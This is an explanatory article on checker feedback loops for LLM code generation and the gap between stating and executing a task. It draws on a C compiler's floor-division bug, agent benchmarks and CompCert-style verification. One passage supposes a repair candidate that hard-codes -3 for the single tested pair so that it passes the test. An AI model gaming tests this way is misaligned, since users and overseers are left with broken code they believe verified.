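# Checker Feedback and the Gap Between Understanding a Task and Executing It in AI Systems

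## The question and the parts of a checked loop

Large language models can often describe a task correctly and then fail to carry it out. The understanding-execution gap, which some papers call the knowing-doing gap, is the difference between how well a system states what a task requires and how well it does the task. A common remedy is to pair the model with a separate program that tests each attempt and reports what failed, so that the model can try again. This method, now standard in coding agents, comes from two older branches of computer science. One is compiler verification, which establishes that a translated program has the same meaning as the original, and the other is program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits a given description. Two separate questions are how much of the agents' success comes from the reports and whether that success helps explain why the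 models failed.

### A compiler that divides wrongly

Suppose a user asks a model to write a compiler for the C programming language, and to write it in Python. Asked how C divides whole numbers, the model answers correctly that the quotient truncates toward zero, so that -7/2 is -3. The model then writes the part of the compiler that does constant folding. A compiler that folds constants works out expressions such as -7/2 during translation and stores the result, so that the finished program never has to do the division. For the division case the model writes one line:

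`return left // right`

Python's `//` operator rounds down, so `-7 // 2` gives -4. C rounds toward zero, so the compiled program contains -4 where C requires -3.

Neither rule is obscure. The working draft of the C23 standard (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines the result of integer division as the algebraic quotient with any fractional part discarded. Zadka and van Rossum (2001) proposed Python's `//` operator in *PEP 238*. They defined `a // b` as the floor of a/b and pointed out that rounding toward zero gives different answers for negative numbers. The error is also easy to miss in use. When an operand is a variable, the compiler emits the processor's divide instruction, which truncates on ordinary hardware. The same program can therefore compute -7/2 as -3 in one place and -4 in another.

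Human programmers make this mistake too. The Python library cffi, which lets Python programs call C code, evaluated C constants with exactly the line above, under a comment reading "do integer division!", until Rigo (2019) replaced it in *Fix C integer division. Add modulo*. An AI-written compiler had a similar bug. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a 100,000-line C compiler that passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, tested that compiler on randomly generated programs and found 11 bugs. One was in constant folding, where the compiler treated every minus sign as if it stood before a signed number. As a result, -8u, an unsigned constant that should wrap round to a large positive value, could come out as -8.

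### The loop, step by step

In the folding example, the model is the generator, which proposes a program, plan or answer. The checker accepts or rejects the proposal by judging it against the specification, a statement of correct behaviour. Software testers have long insisted on a separate checker, which they call the oracle. William Howden wrote in 1981, in a passage that DevelopSense reproduces, that testing requires "an external mechanism" for judging output. Finding an oracle is often hard. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys methods for telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each result.

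The folding function has a simple oracle, a set of gold-standard tests that pair inputs with trusted expected outputs. The checker re-runs all of them on every new candidate. The trusted outputs can come from a compiler that already works. For example, Rigo's tests for cffi computed a handful of divisions and remainders with negative operands and failed if any result differed from a C compiler's result for the same expression.

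A pass through the loop begins with a candidate, here the folding function with its `//`. The checker then executes it by compiling a small C program and running the result. Reading the code is a poor substitute for running it. In an example from *SolidCoder* (2026), a model predicted the behaviour of a faulty list-rotation program without running it and judged the program correct, but the program stopped immediately with an assertion error when it was run.

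The next step is the verdict. If the tests contain only positive numbers (7/2 gives 3, 100/7 gives 14), the candidate passes them all, so the checker accepts it and the loop ends with the bug still in the code. If one test divides -7 by 2, the checker rejects the candidate. The checker alone must decide the verdict. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, built their system so that only external code could accept a candidate, regardless of the model's report on its own work.

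After a rejection the checker returns feedback. A bare "test failed" would do, but a more useful message has explicit parts:

```
location: constant folding, operator /, operands -7 and 2
observed: -4
expected: -3
```

This is structured feedback, where "structured" refers to the content rather than the layout. When Ray and Goyal put the same three items into ordinary prose, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 35 of 50 test games, compared with 36 when the items were in named fields. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 29 with either layout.

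The generator then produces a new candidate. Rigo's repair is good. It divides with `//` and adds one if the operands have opposite signs and the division leaves a remainder. A worse candidate might return -3 for this one pair of numbers, change nothing else, and still pass the new test. Removing such errors can take a series of counterexamples, which are concrete cases where a candidate violates the specification. The checker also re-runs the old tests, since a repair can break what used to work. Late in Carlini's project, new features often broke existing functionality, and Carlini added an automatic check that blocked such changes.

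Last, the loop needs a stopping rule. Under the usual rule, described by Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, the loop stops when a candidate passes or when it reaches a fixed number of repairs, in which case it returns an error. Without the limit, a loop can run forever or alternate between two repairs that each undo the other. Designers mostly choose the limit by intuition. Across the code generation, test generation and code translation tools that Kiecker and colleagues ran, the first three or four repairs produced most of the gain possible with ten.

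### Sound checkers and wrong verdicts

A sound checker never accepts a candidate that violates its specification. Formal verifiers are the clearest examples, since they accept a program only after proving that it meets its stated conditions. In *Djinnlang* (2026), an experimental programming language, a model writes the implementation, the Dafny language's verifier checks it, and a driver program returns any verification errors to the model. Only code that passes verification reaches the compiler.

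Soundness concerns the checker's own specification, not what the user wants. For example, the specification for the tests with only positive numbers is a short table of inputs and outputs. The checker is sound because it never accepts a candidate that contradicts the table, but it accepts a compiler that gets -7/2 wrong. Its specification is incomplete, meaning that it omits some behaviour that matters to the user.

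For this reason, a checker's error rates have to be defined by the user's real standard. The false acceptance rate is the probability that the checker accepts a candidate, given that the candidate is wrong by that standard. For the floor-division bug, this rate depends far more on the choice of test cases than on their number. Rounding down and truncating give different results only when the operands have opposite signs and the division leaves a remainder, so even a test on -8 and 2 misses the error. If a tester draws operands at random from a wide range of positive and negative integers, nearly half of all pairs will expose it. Ten such tests will all miss it about once in a thousand times, but ten thousand tests on positive numbers will miss it every time.

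A checker that is itself a trained model can err even on cases that a specification covers. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports the opposite of the compiler bug. The task needed division that rounds down, but one candidate program truncated instead. A learned scoring model still ranked it third, and a further filter removed it.

A checker can also make the opposite error, false rejection, by refusing a candidate that the user would have been right to accept. For example, the 1989 C standard let each compiler maker decide whether an inexact quotient with a negative operand rounded up or down. Gwyn (1996) drafted wording for the later rule in *Specify truncation for signed integer division*, partly because this choice of rounding surprised programmers who came from Fortran. If the user wants a compiler for the 1989 language, -4 is a legal answer as long as the remainder operator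 is consistent with it, and a test that accepts only -3 rejects a correct program.

### Two readings of "account for"

The claim that a lack of checking explains the understanding-execution gap can mean either that models fail because nobody checks them or that adding a checker removes the failures. Most of the evidence for checked loops bears on the second meaning, and it doesn't by itself establish the first.

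In the folding example, the test on -7 and 2 stops the loop from accepting a compiler that folds with `//`, so the checker works for this bug. But it doesn't show why the model wrote `//`. `//` may be the most common way to divide whole numbers in the Python code the model trained on. Or the rule about C, which the model can state when asked, may have no influence while the model is writing Python. The test would also have caught the bug in a model that had never learned the rule, so catching it doesn't help identify which of the three causes was responsible.

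Regehr's work on the AI-written compiler supports one of the two readings but not the other. The procedure was a checked loop with a person in the middle: generate random C programs, find one that the compiler translated wrongly, shrink it to a few lines, and hand it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex for a fix and a new regression test. After 11 fixes, two overnight runs of about 200,000 random programs each found no more bugs. This strongly supports the remedial reading, at least for the part of C that the random programs cover. Yet Regehr thought the bugs looked like the work of someone who had not read the C standard closely. That is an impression, not an experimental result, but it attributes the bugs to how the agents used the language definition rather than to the absence of a tester.

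A missing checker can explain why an error survives into the delivered program, but not why someone wrote it. The bug in cffi, for example, lasted until 2019 because no earlier test caught it. In a later post, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), Regehr wrote that the compiler would not have had its miscompilation bugs, 34 by then, if the random program generators had been in the loop from the start. If a checker would have prevented a failure, its absence is in some sense a cause, but the same reasoning applies to other absences. A sentence in the prompt about negative operands might have prevented the model's division bug. Using Rust as the host language would also have prevented it, because Rust's division operator truncates as C's does and the model's habitual line would have been correct. To favour one of these causes over the others, an experimenter has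 to change the conditions under which the model writes the line, with no checker present, and see whether the error goes away.

### Four changes at once

The remedial reading has its own difficulty, because adding a checker changes several things at once. Compared with one unaided attempt, a loop gives the generator more attempts and lets the checker select which one counts. It also supplies information about the failure (the rejected program, the place where it went wrong, and the observed -4) and about the task, since the expected -3 is a fact about C whether or not anyone has made a mistake.

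The first two parts can produce a large gain without feedback. Suppose the model writes a correct folding function in 40% of its attempts, independently each time. The chance that at least one of five attempts is correct is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so a reliable checker that picks out a correct attempt raises success from 40% to about 92%. This is resampling, which means giving the model the same prompt again without telling it what went wrong. Without the checker, choosing among the five at random succeeds only 40% of the time. Success also stays at 40% if the checker tests only positive numbers, because it then accepts the first attempt whether or not it is correct.

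A study that compares a loop with a single attempt attributes all of this to feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) is typical. It gave four models error messages and failed test cases on 32 problems, found that all four improved substantially on their single-attempt results, and concluded that models can use execution feedback. That may well be true, but the comparison cannot establish it. The 32 problems were also among those the models had failed most often, and on problems chosen this way, a second try without feedback would probably have raised the scores somewhat.

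Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran the missing control, which was retrying without feedback. On 378 short Python tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% at the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight retries with test feedback, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. With the same number of retries and no feedback, it solved 74.9%. The checker decided when to stop in both arms, so checking itself may still have helped, but the result is evidence against the assumption that the content of the feedback produced the gain, at least in small models. At 7 billion parameters, the two arms were statistically tied.

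Verma's feedback contained both the observed and the expected value, so it mixed information about the failure with information about the task. Ray and Goyal separated the two in small text-adventure games, allowing four model calls in every condition. The larger of their two models won 14 of 50 games when it received only the validator's raw error message. It won 18 when the feedback also gave the location of the failure and the rejected command, and 36 when the feedback also listed commands the game would accept at that point. Most of the gain therefore came from facts about the game, which a designer can sometimes supply before the first attempt.

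Kiecker and colleagues show how much the timing can distort a result. They ran two versions of one code-writing tool. One had the test cases in its opening prompt, and the other saw them only in feedback after a failure. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% in the version that had already seen the tests and by 871% in the version that had not. The two then converged toward similar results. The second version's results alone would have made feedback look enormously powerful.

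Controls can go wrong in subtler ways. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with resampling on four models. Contrary to Verma's result for small models, it found that repair did at least as well as resampling on all but the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters. But the repair arm always took the model's most probable output, while the resampling arm drew at random. The paper acknowledges that the comparison therefore changed both the method and the way outputs were chosen.

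## The gap between understanding a task and carrying it out

If an AI system writes a C compiler that folds -7/2 to -4, the compiler is wrong, but the mistake alone doesn't show a gap between understanding and execution. A system that had never learned C's rounding rule could make the same mistake. A correct result is also ambiguous, since a system can act correctly despite misunderstanding the situation. To find a gap, an experimenter needs to score, on the same case, both what the system can state about the task and what it does. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked 18 AI systems factual questions about a situation and, separately, what to do next in it. When the six most accurate systems got at least one fact wrong, they still chose a correct action 62–70% of the time.

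The early evidence came from games. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. The best model on NetHack, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.5% progress. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when asked. This suggests a gap between understanding and execution, but answering a direct question about rotten food is easier than remembering the danger in the middle of a long game.

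*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. According to the summary in *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), models gave a correct rationale for 87% of decisions, yet still took the option that looked best so far over the one they had just derived. Reinforcement learning narrowed this gap. In a similar test in *PaperGuide* (2026), the main problem was the reasoning itself, which was wrong in 86% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's steps. The model reasoned correctly in the other 13.7% and chose correctly in 41.6% of those, so it failed to act on correct reasoning in 8% of all steps.

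When the two scores differ, at least four causes are possible. The system may judge correctly but fail to act on its judgement. It may make rare errors that compound over many steps. It may lose track of the state of the task and apply the right rule to the wrong situation. Or it may describe the task fluently without any working knowledge of it. These causes can occur together, but they lead to different predictions about what effect a checker's feedback should have.

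### Correct judgements that do not reach the action

Deb and Krishnan's own experiment assigns a dollar cost to failing to act. The agent restocks an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden processes, including port congestion, supplier trouble and shifts in demand, drive the importer's costs, but the agent sees only noisy weekly symptoms. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The agent must write down its reasons for every order. A separate language model then reads only those reasons and records which problems the agent named.

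Some earlier benchmarks scored agents against a policy that could read the hidden state, so a shortfall could mean either ignorance or inaction. The reference policy in STOCKTAKE sees only what the agent sees. It calculates the probability of each hidden condition from the weekly symptoms, samples about 200 possible futures, and takes the cheapest action on a short menu. A much simpler floor policy restocks to a fixed level and ignores every symptom. The agent's skill is its position between the two:

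`skill = (floor cost − agent cost) / (floor cost − reference cost)`

In one episode the floor policy spent $9,101, the reference averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26.

Four models, run for 50 episodes each, named 84–88% of the hidden problems, on average less than half a week after onset. Their skill scores varied much more: 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, -0.13 for Grok 4.5 and -0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models with negative scores named problems fastest, but they would have spent less on average if they had ignored the symptoms and followed the floor policy.

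This is good evidence that noticing problems is not what separates the four models. It is weaker evidence that they knew what to do and didn't do it, because a model can name a problem without knowing how much to order. The reference policy has the true probabilities of how long each problem lasts, while the models have only a qualitative description. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 had diagnosed port congestion and run out of stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit. This followed from its written reasoning, which missed that the congestion was holding up those units. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered too much. It responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 more units when 117 were already in transit and demand was about 20 a week.

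Deb and Krishnan also counted how often a correctly diagnosed week still ended in a stockout, which was 34–43% of the time in episodes with long disruptions. Diagnosis therefore doesn't guarantee protection. But diagnosed weeks had more stockouts than undiagnosed ones for every model, since a disruption bad enough to notice is also more likely to empty the shelves, so the rate doesn't measure how many of the stockouts a better response would have prevented.

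Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for the model's judgement inside the network instead of in its written reasons. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, either a calculator or a search engine. A tool counted as necessary for a model if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten tries without one. By this standard, four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made the wrong choice on 26.5–54.0% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and on 30.8–41.8% of 817 factual questions.

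The researchers then trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. One predicted whether a tool was necessary and the other whether the model would call it. Both probes often succeeded, although necessity was harder to decode for factual questions. However, the two probes had learned directions almost at right angles to each other at the point that determines the next word, so the signal for "necessary" overlapped little with the signal for "call". In the two models whose errors they traced, the necessity probe was right and the action was wrong in most mismatches.

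Whether this means a model is ignoring its own judgement depends on what the probe detects. Cheng and colleagues trained it on the correct labels, so it may detect a cue, such as the length of an arithmetic expression, that the network represents but doesn't use to decide whether to call a calculator. Some mismatches also waste a call without necessarily affecting the answer. In 38.2% of all the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B called the calculator although it could reliably solve the problem alone. Still, the information the probe detected was usable. When the researchers let the probe force or block the call, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

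A grid-world experiment shows that information decodable from a model's activations need not control its behaviour. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could read from gpt-oss-20b's activations how settled its choice of move was. Yet adding a direction associated with a chosen move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size. Text had far more influence. When they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even at 0.95 or above.

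If a model judges a situation correctly but does not act on that judgement, feedback that repeats the judgement should add little. For example, telling an agent that the port is congested is no use if it has just written the same thing. Feedback that names an acceptable action should work much better, as Okcu and colleagues' inserted sentences did. A rejection alone could also help, as long as the model's choice varies between attempts.

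### Errors that compound over many steps

A gap can also appear when every judgement and action is nearly always right. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability 0.99, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting them all right. Anyone who questions the model about a single step will conclude that it understands the task, but it will fail the whole task almost two times in three.

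Now let a sound checker examine each step and allow one retry. A step fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the chance of finishing is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every step is equally reliable, steps fail independently, and one uncorrected error ruins the task.
- The checker's specification covers everything that matters at each step, and the checker never rejects a correct one.
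- A rejected step leaves no damage behind.
- The retry is as reliable as the first attempt and independent of it.

The result is sensitive to some of them.

| Arrangement | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No checker | 37% |
| Each step checked, one independent retry | 99% |
| Same, but the checker accepts a fifth of wrong steps | 81% |
| Same as the 99% case, but a retry repeats the error half the time | 61% |
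| One check at the end, one complete second attempt | 60% |

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A model that tends to write `//` will probably write it again, and if it always does, a checker can only report the failure. The assumption that one error is fatal is too pessimistic for many tasks. When Li and colleagues replayed wrong decisions in simulated household tasks, 86–90% of them added at most one step.

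If errors of this kind cause the gap, checking should help a great deal, and it should help more as tasks grow longer. The content of the checker's message should hardly matter, because the model will usually get the step right on another try.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how adherence to a plan changes with its length. Three models each wrote a plan, then worked through the task in a standard loop of reasoning and action. The plan stayed in the prompt, but nothing enforced it. A rule-based program checked whether the declared steps occurred in order, allowing extra actions in between. The models kept to their plans in 12–45% of runs across household tasks, web navigation in the Mind2Web benchmark and software repair. On the household tasks, the rate was 37–50% for plans of four or five steps and 5–21% for plans of six or seven.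 The models never kept to a plan of more than ten steps.

Errors compounding at a steady rate explain only part of the drop on longer plans. If each step had a fixed chance of being carried out as planned, DeepSeek-V4's 37% on the shorter plans would imply about 24% on the longer ones, close to the 21% that Oota and colleagues measured. For Gemma-4-26B, the same calculation predicts a fall from 50% to 36%, but the measured figure was 5%. Longer plans may come with harder tasks, or the model may lose track of which step it is on.

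Enforcing the plan in software raised DeepSeek-V4's success on household tasks from 48% to as much as 92%. The 92% came from a method that carries out several candidate plans and has a judge select the best result. To account for these extra attempts, Oota and colleagues also ran the plain loop three times and had the same judge choose. The enforced method still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on these tasks, depending on the model. Another enforced method, which divides the task into subgoals, reached 84% without trying several candidate plans.

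These results show that a model may not follow the plan it declares, but they don't show whether it forgot the plan or abandoned it for good reason. DeepSeek-V4 kept to its plan in 27% of household runs and succeeded in 48%, so at least a fifth of the runs succeeded after departing from the plan. The measurement is also rough. The checking program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35.

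### Losing track of the state

A model can also know the rules and the goal but be wrong about the current state of the task. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as memory-less functions. The program around the model manages the state, and the model has to reconstruct the situation from whatever history the program puts in the prompt.

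Li and colleagues tested this reconstruction by freezing agents' histories at 19,663 points and asking separate questions about the last action's outcome, the objects the agent was carrying, and other facts. A wrong answer suggests a misreading. If every answer is right but the action is wrong, the diagnosis depends on whether the questions covered everything the decision required. Under their exact condition, the questions are sufficient if and only if at least one action is right in every situation that shares the same correct answers. Otherwise, a system could answer every question correctly and still have no way to know what to do.

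The researchers then generated 1,200 situations that meet the condition. Each history established several facts, and the model had to apply the first rule in a list whose condition held. JEV, a commercial model that picks from a set of options without writing out any reasoning, chose correctly in 79% of cases when given the history and in 100% when given only a list of the facts. It could answer nearly every question about the individual facts in the history but sometimes failed to combine them. When the researchers added those answers to the history, JEV's score rose to 97%, with no new outside information.

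Longer histories make this harder. On household tasks where the agent still had to search for an object, JEV's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% once the history exceeded seven steps. Yet up to 15 irrelevant steps between the decisive observation and the decision lowered no competent system's accuracy by more than three points. The difficulty seems to come much more from combining many observations, such as all the places already searched, than from the age of any one of them.

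Feedback should therefore help if it includes an accurate summary of the current state, and the summary should help about as much without a verdict. The "observed" line in a rejection message may work only because it provides such a summary. However, in a sample of real household decisions, listing relevant facts raised JEV's accuracy by only 5 points, while stating the next subgoal raised it by 16. JEV mostly had the relevant facts already but lacked the next subgoal.

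### Understanding that is only description

The remaining possibility is that the model understood little to begin with. A model can restate a problem in expert vocabulary by rearranging the words of the question, and a grader may mistake this for understanding.

In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models write full reports on 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling. Most reports scored between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10 on a generic rubric, but these scores had almost no agreement with those of medal-winning students who graded the reports (0.012, where 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.673 when the researchers replaced the rubric with criteria specific to each problem, which a language model drafted and experts verified.

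The new criteria covered seven stages, from identifying the problem to analysing the results. Models came close to expert level in identifying and formulating problems. They typically scored 4–6 out of 10 for assumptions, model construction and solution, and 2–3 for code and validation of results. Within the Qwen family, increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters improved scores in the early stages but barely changed them in the late ones. The most common fault in the solving stage was failing to give a solution that a reader could check, and in the coding stage it was code that wouldn't run.

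Liu and colleagues call this decline in scores across stages a comprehension-execution gap. But the stages test different things, so a score of 8 for restating a problem isn't comparable to a score of 3 for working code. People may find the later stages harder too. A model that understood everything but coded badly would show the same decline as one that only paraphrased well. They also found that later stages rarely corrected earlier mistakes, perhaps partly because the procedure had the model solve subtasks in a fixed order and then assembled the answers.

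Questions the model can't answer by paraphrasing would better distinguish between the two explanations. In the compiler example, the model stated that C truncates toward zero and also worked out that -7/2 is -3, which is some evidence that it could apply the rule. A tester could also ask for the results of a dozen unfamiliar divisions before asking for any code.

If a model can only describe a task, retrying without new information should help little, because the model has no correct procedure to land on in a later attempt. Feedback that includes expected values should let the model fix the cases the checker reports, but the model will probably keep failing the others, so the gain should shrink on fresh tests.

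### The gap in 2026 models

Most of these studies used models well behind the current best. Li and colleagues' results, from October 2026, include GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, and 17 faster systems that choose without reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of the 19,663 situations with each outcome for four of the systems.

| System | Facts and action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact and the action wrong |
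|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 41.6 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| JEV | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that stronger systems make a larger share of their errors after reading everything correctly (49% for Kev-9B and 85% for GPT-6.1). That share rose because misreadings fell faster than these errors, which fell from 18.4% of situations to 9.9%, so it doesn't mean the gap is widening.

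Even 9.9% overstates the problem for GPT-6.1. In three simulated environments, the researchers could calculate whether an action marked wrong was as good as the listed one. This was true of 34%, 64% and 96% of the errors GPT-6.1 made after a correct reading. In customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1 often replied to the user or checked a record again when the answer key called for an immediate change, and the scoring counted this caution as an error.

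The 1,200 generated situations are a cleaner test, and GPT-6.1 made a different kind of mistake on them. It chose correctly in 93% of cases, and it had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. When a model reasons before it acts, most of its remaining errors on these problems seem to come from misreading the situation.

The gap is still clear among the faster systems. Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer record so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Gemma-4-31B and two other systems answered every factual question about the altered records correctly but changed their action in only 22–57% of matched cases.

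All of these are single decisions from fixed histories, so they don't measure how a model's own mistakes compound. Deb and Krishnan ran STOCKTAKE's 26-week task in July 2026 with models older than GPT-6.1, and the best agent achieved less than two-thirds of the reference policy's improvement over the floor.

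## How compilers are verified, from proof to re-running tests

Scoring an agent that orders stock required a simulation and a reference policy, because nobody can write down the right order in advance. Compilation is much easier to check. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, called compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". The specification is that if compilation succeeds, the compiled code should behave as the meaning of the source program prescribes.

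According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the first proof that a compiler meets this specification appeared in 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions. Today's methods range from a proof covering every program a compiler could translate to gold-standard tests.

### The CompCert theorem

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as its input prescribes. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version that translated a large subset of C into PowerPC assembly code. The proof is written in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. A proof assistant accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel can check every step.

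The proof counts as behaviour only what an outside observer could see. A program can terminate, run forever or "go wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Its behaviour also includes its sequence of inputs and outputs. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled code, and `S ⇓ B` for "S runs with behaviour B". The semantic preservation theorem is then:

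`∀ S, C, B ∉ Wrong:  Comp(S) = OK(C)  ∧  S ⇓ B  ⟹  C ⇓ B`

If the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and S has a behaviour B that does not go wrong, then C also has behaviour B.

The condition `Comp(S) = OK(C)` allows the compiler to refuse a program, so a useless compiler that refused every program would still satisfy the theorem. The theorem rules out only a compiler producing wrong code without reporting an error.

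The condition `B ∉ Wrong` means that the guarantee does not cover programs that go wrong, so the optimiser can make changes that a requirement of identical behaviour would forbid. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the optimiser may delete the division. The compiled program then runs normally where the source program would have gone wrong.

This form of the theorem also assumes that S and C are deterministic, meaning that each has only one possible behaviour for given inputs. The C standard lets compilers evaluate parts of an expression in different orders, so CompCert's formal definition of C fixes one order.

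Suppose the CompCert pass that folds constants used Python's rule for division. A C program that prints -7/2 should print -3, but the compiled code would print -4. The compiler's correctness theorem would be false, so nobody could complete the proof, whether or not anyone had thought to test a negative operand. A test suite shows only that the compiler compiles the programs in the suite correctly.

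The proof covers infinitely many programs by following their execution one step at a time. For each pass of the compiler, it defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the transformed one. It then shows, for every kind of instruction, that a step from matching states leads to matching states again, with the same inputs and outputs. If the starting states match, the whole runs match, however long they are. If two passes each preserve behaviour, so does running one after the other, and the same holds for a longer sequence, such as the 14 passes of the early CompCert.

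The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, 76% of which were the correctness proof. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 7% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard open-source compiler, at its first optimisation level, and 12% slower than those compiled at its second.

A user of CompCert still has to trust several things:

- the formal definitions of C and of PowerPC assembly
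- the parser, assembler and linker, which had no proof
- the software that turned the Coq code into a runnable compiler
- Coq itself

Leroy thought the formal definitions of C and PowerPC assembly were the most delicate part of the verification. But an error in only one of them would often be discovered during the proof. For example, if the definition of C had division rounding down, nobody could prove that the PowerPC divide instruction, which truncates, implements it.

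### Checking each translation instead

Translation validation compares each of the compiler's outputs with its input instead of proving the compiler itself correct. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the method in 1998. Necula applied it to GCC in 2000, comparing the program before and after each pass.

Suppose an optimiser replaces `x = a + b; y = a + b` with `x = a + b; y = x` to save an addition. A typical validator works like this:

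1. The compiler runs as usual and produces its output.
2. The validator pairs points in the source with points in the output, here the start and end of the fragment.
3. It executes both versions symbolically, starting from unknowns a₀ and b₀ instead of numbers. Both end with x = a₀ + b₀ and y = a₀ + b₀.
4. It compares the results. If two formulas look different, it can call an automatic theorem prover to find out whether they are always equal.
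5. It accepts the output if all the results match and rejects it otherwise.

This comparison covers every value of a and b, while a test with a = 2 and b = 3 would check only one case. Loops are harder because the validator has to find a relation between the two programs that holds on every iteration.

If the compiler folds -7/2 to -4, the validator computes -3 from the source and rejects the output. The compiler will translate most other programs correctly, and the validator can accept those, so the bug remains in the compiler but cannot affect any accepted program.

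No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so a sound validator must reject some correct translations. A validator may also have bugs, so by itself it gives a weaker guarantee than a verified compiler.

Tristan and Leroy closed that gap by proving validators correct in Coq. Writing `S ≈ C` for "C preserves the behaviour of S", a verified validator comes with a proof of:

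`∀ S, C:  Validate(S, C) = true  ⟹  S ≈ C`

A short wrapper then runs the unproved pass, returns its output if the validator accepts it, and otherwise reports an error. Leroy pointed out that the pass and its wrapper together meet the definition of a verified compiler. Tristan and Leroy built validators for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions to make better use of the processor, and for lazy code motion, which moves repeated calculations to places where they run less often.

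This argument doesn't depend on how the unproved pass works. A programmer could replace it with a different algorithm, or with a language model, without changing the proof. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 studies of language models in compilation and concludes that any model that edits code directly needs a validation step of this kind. The alternative is to let the model choose only from transformations that the compiler already performs. The result is then as safe as those transformations, but the model can't discover new ones.

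### Why the checker can be simpler than the generator

Register allocation is a clear example of a task that is hard to do and easy to check. A program may use hundreds of variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers, the small, fast storage slots that hold the values it is computing with. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at the same time, because storing one overwrites the other.

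A compiler can represent register assignment as a graph. Each variable is a point, and a line joins two variables if the program needs both at once. Assigning registers means colouring the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Finding a good colouring is NP-hard. With 100 variables and 16 registers there are 16¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, and compilers search them using intricate heuristics. Checking a proposed assignment takes one comparison per line, which is at most 4,950 comparisons for 100 variables.

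CompCert divides the work accordingly. Ordinary, unproved code does the colouring, using a heuristic that Leroy considered difficult to prove correct directly. A small proved checker then tests three conditions:

- No two variables that conflict have the same location.
- No variable is in a register that something else will overwrite, for instance during a function call.
- Whole numbers and floating-point numbers are each in the right kind of location.

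If any condition fails, compilation stops. The checker does not measure quality, so it would also accept a wasteful assignment that kept nearly everything in slow memory.

Checking three conditions is enough only because other parts of the argument have been proved. If the graph lacked a line, the checker would accept an assignment that destroys a value, so CompCert builds the graph with proved code. Leroy also had to prove that a valid colouring preserves the program's behaviour. His proof requires a variable and its assigned location to hold the same value only while the program still needs that variable. Requiring this at all times would have ruled out most sharing of locations. The checker can be short because these proofs show that conditions that are easy to check guarantee the program's behaviour is preserved, and not every task has such a theorem.

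### Random testing of proved and unproved compilers

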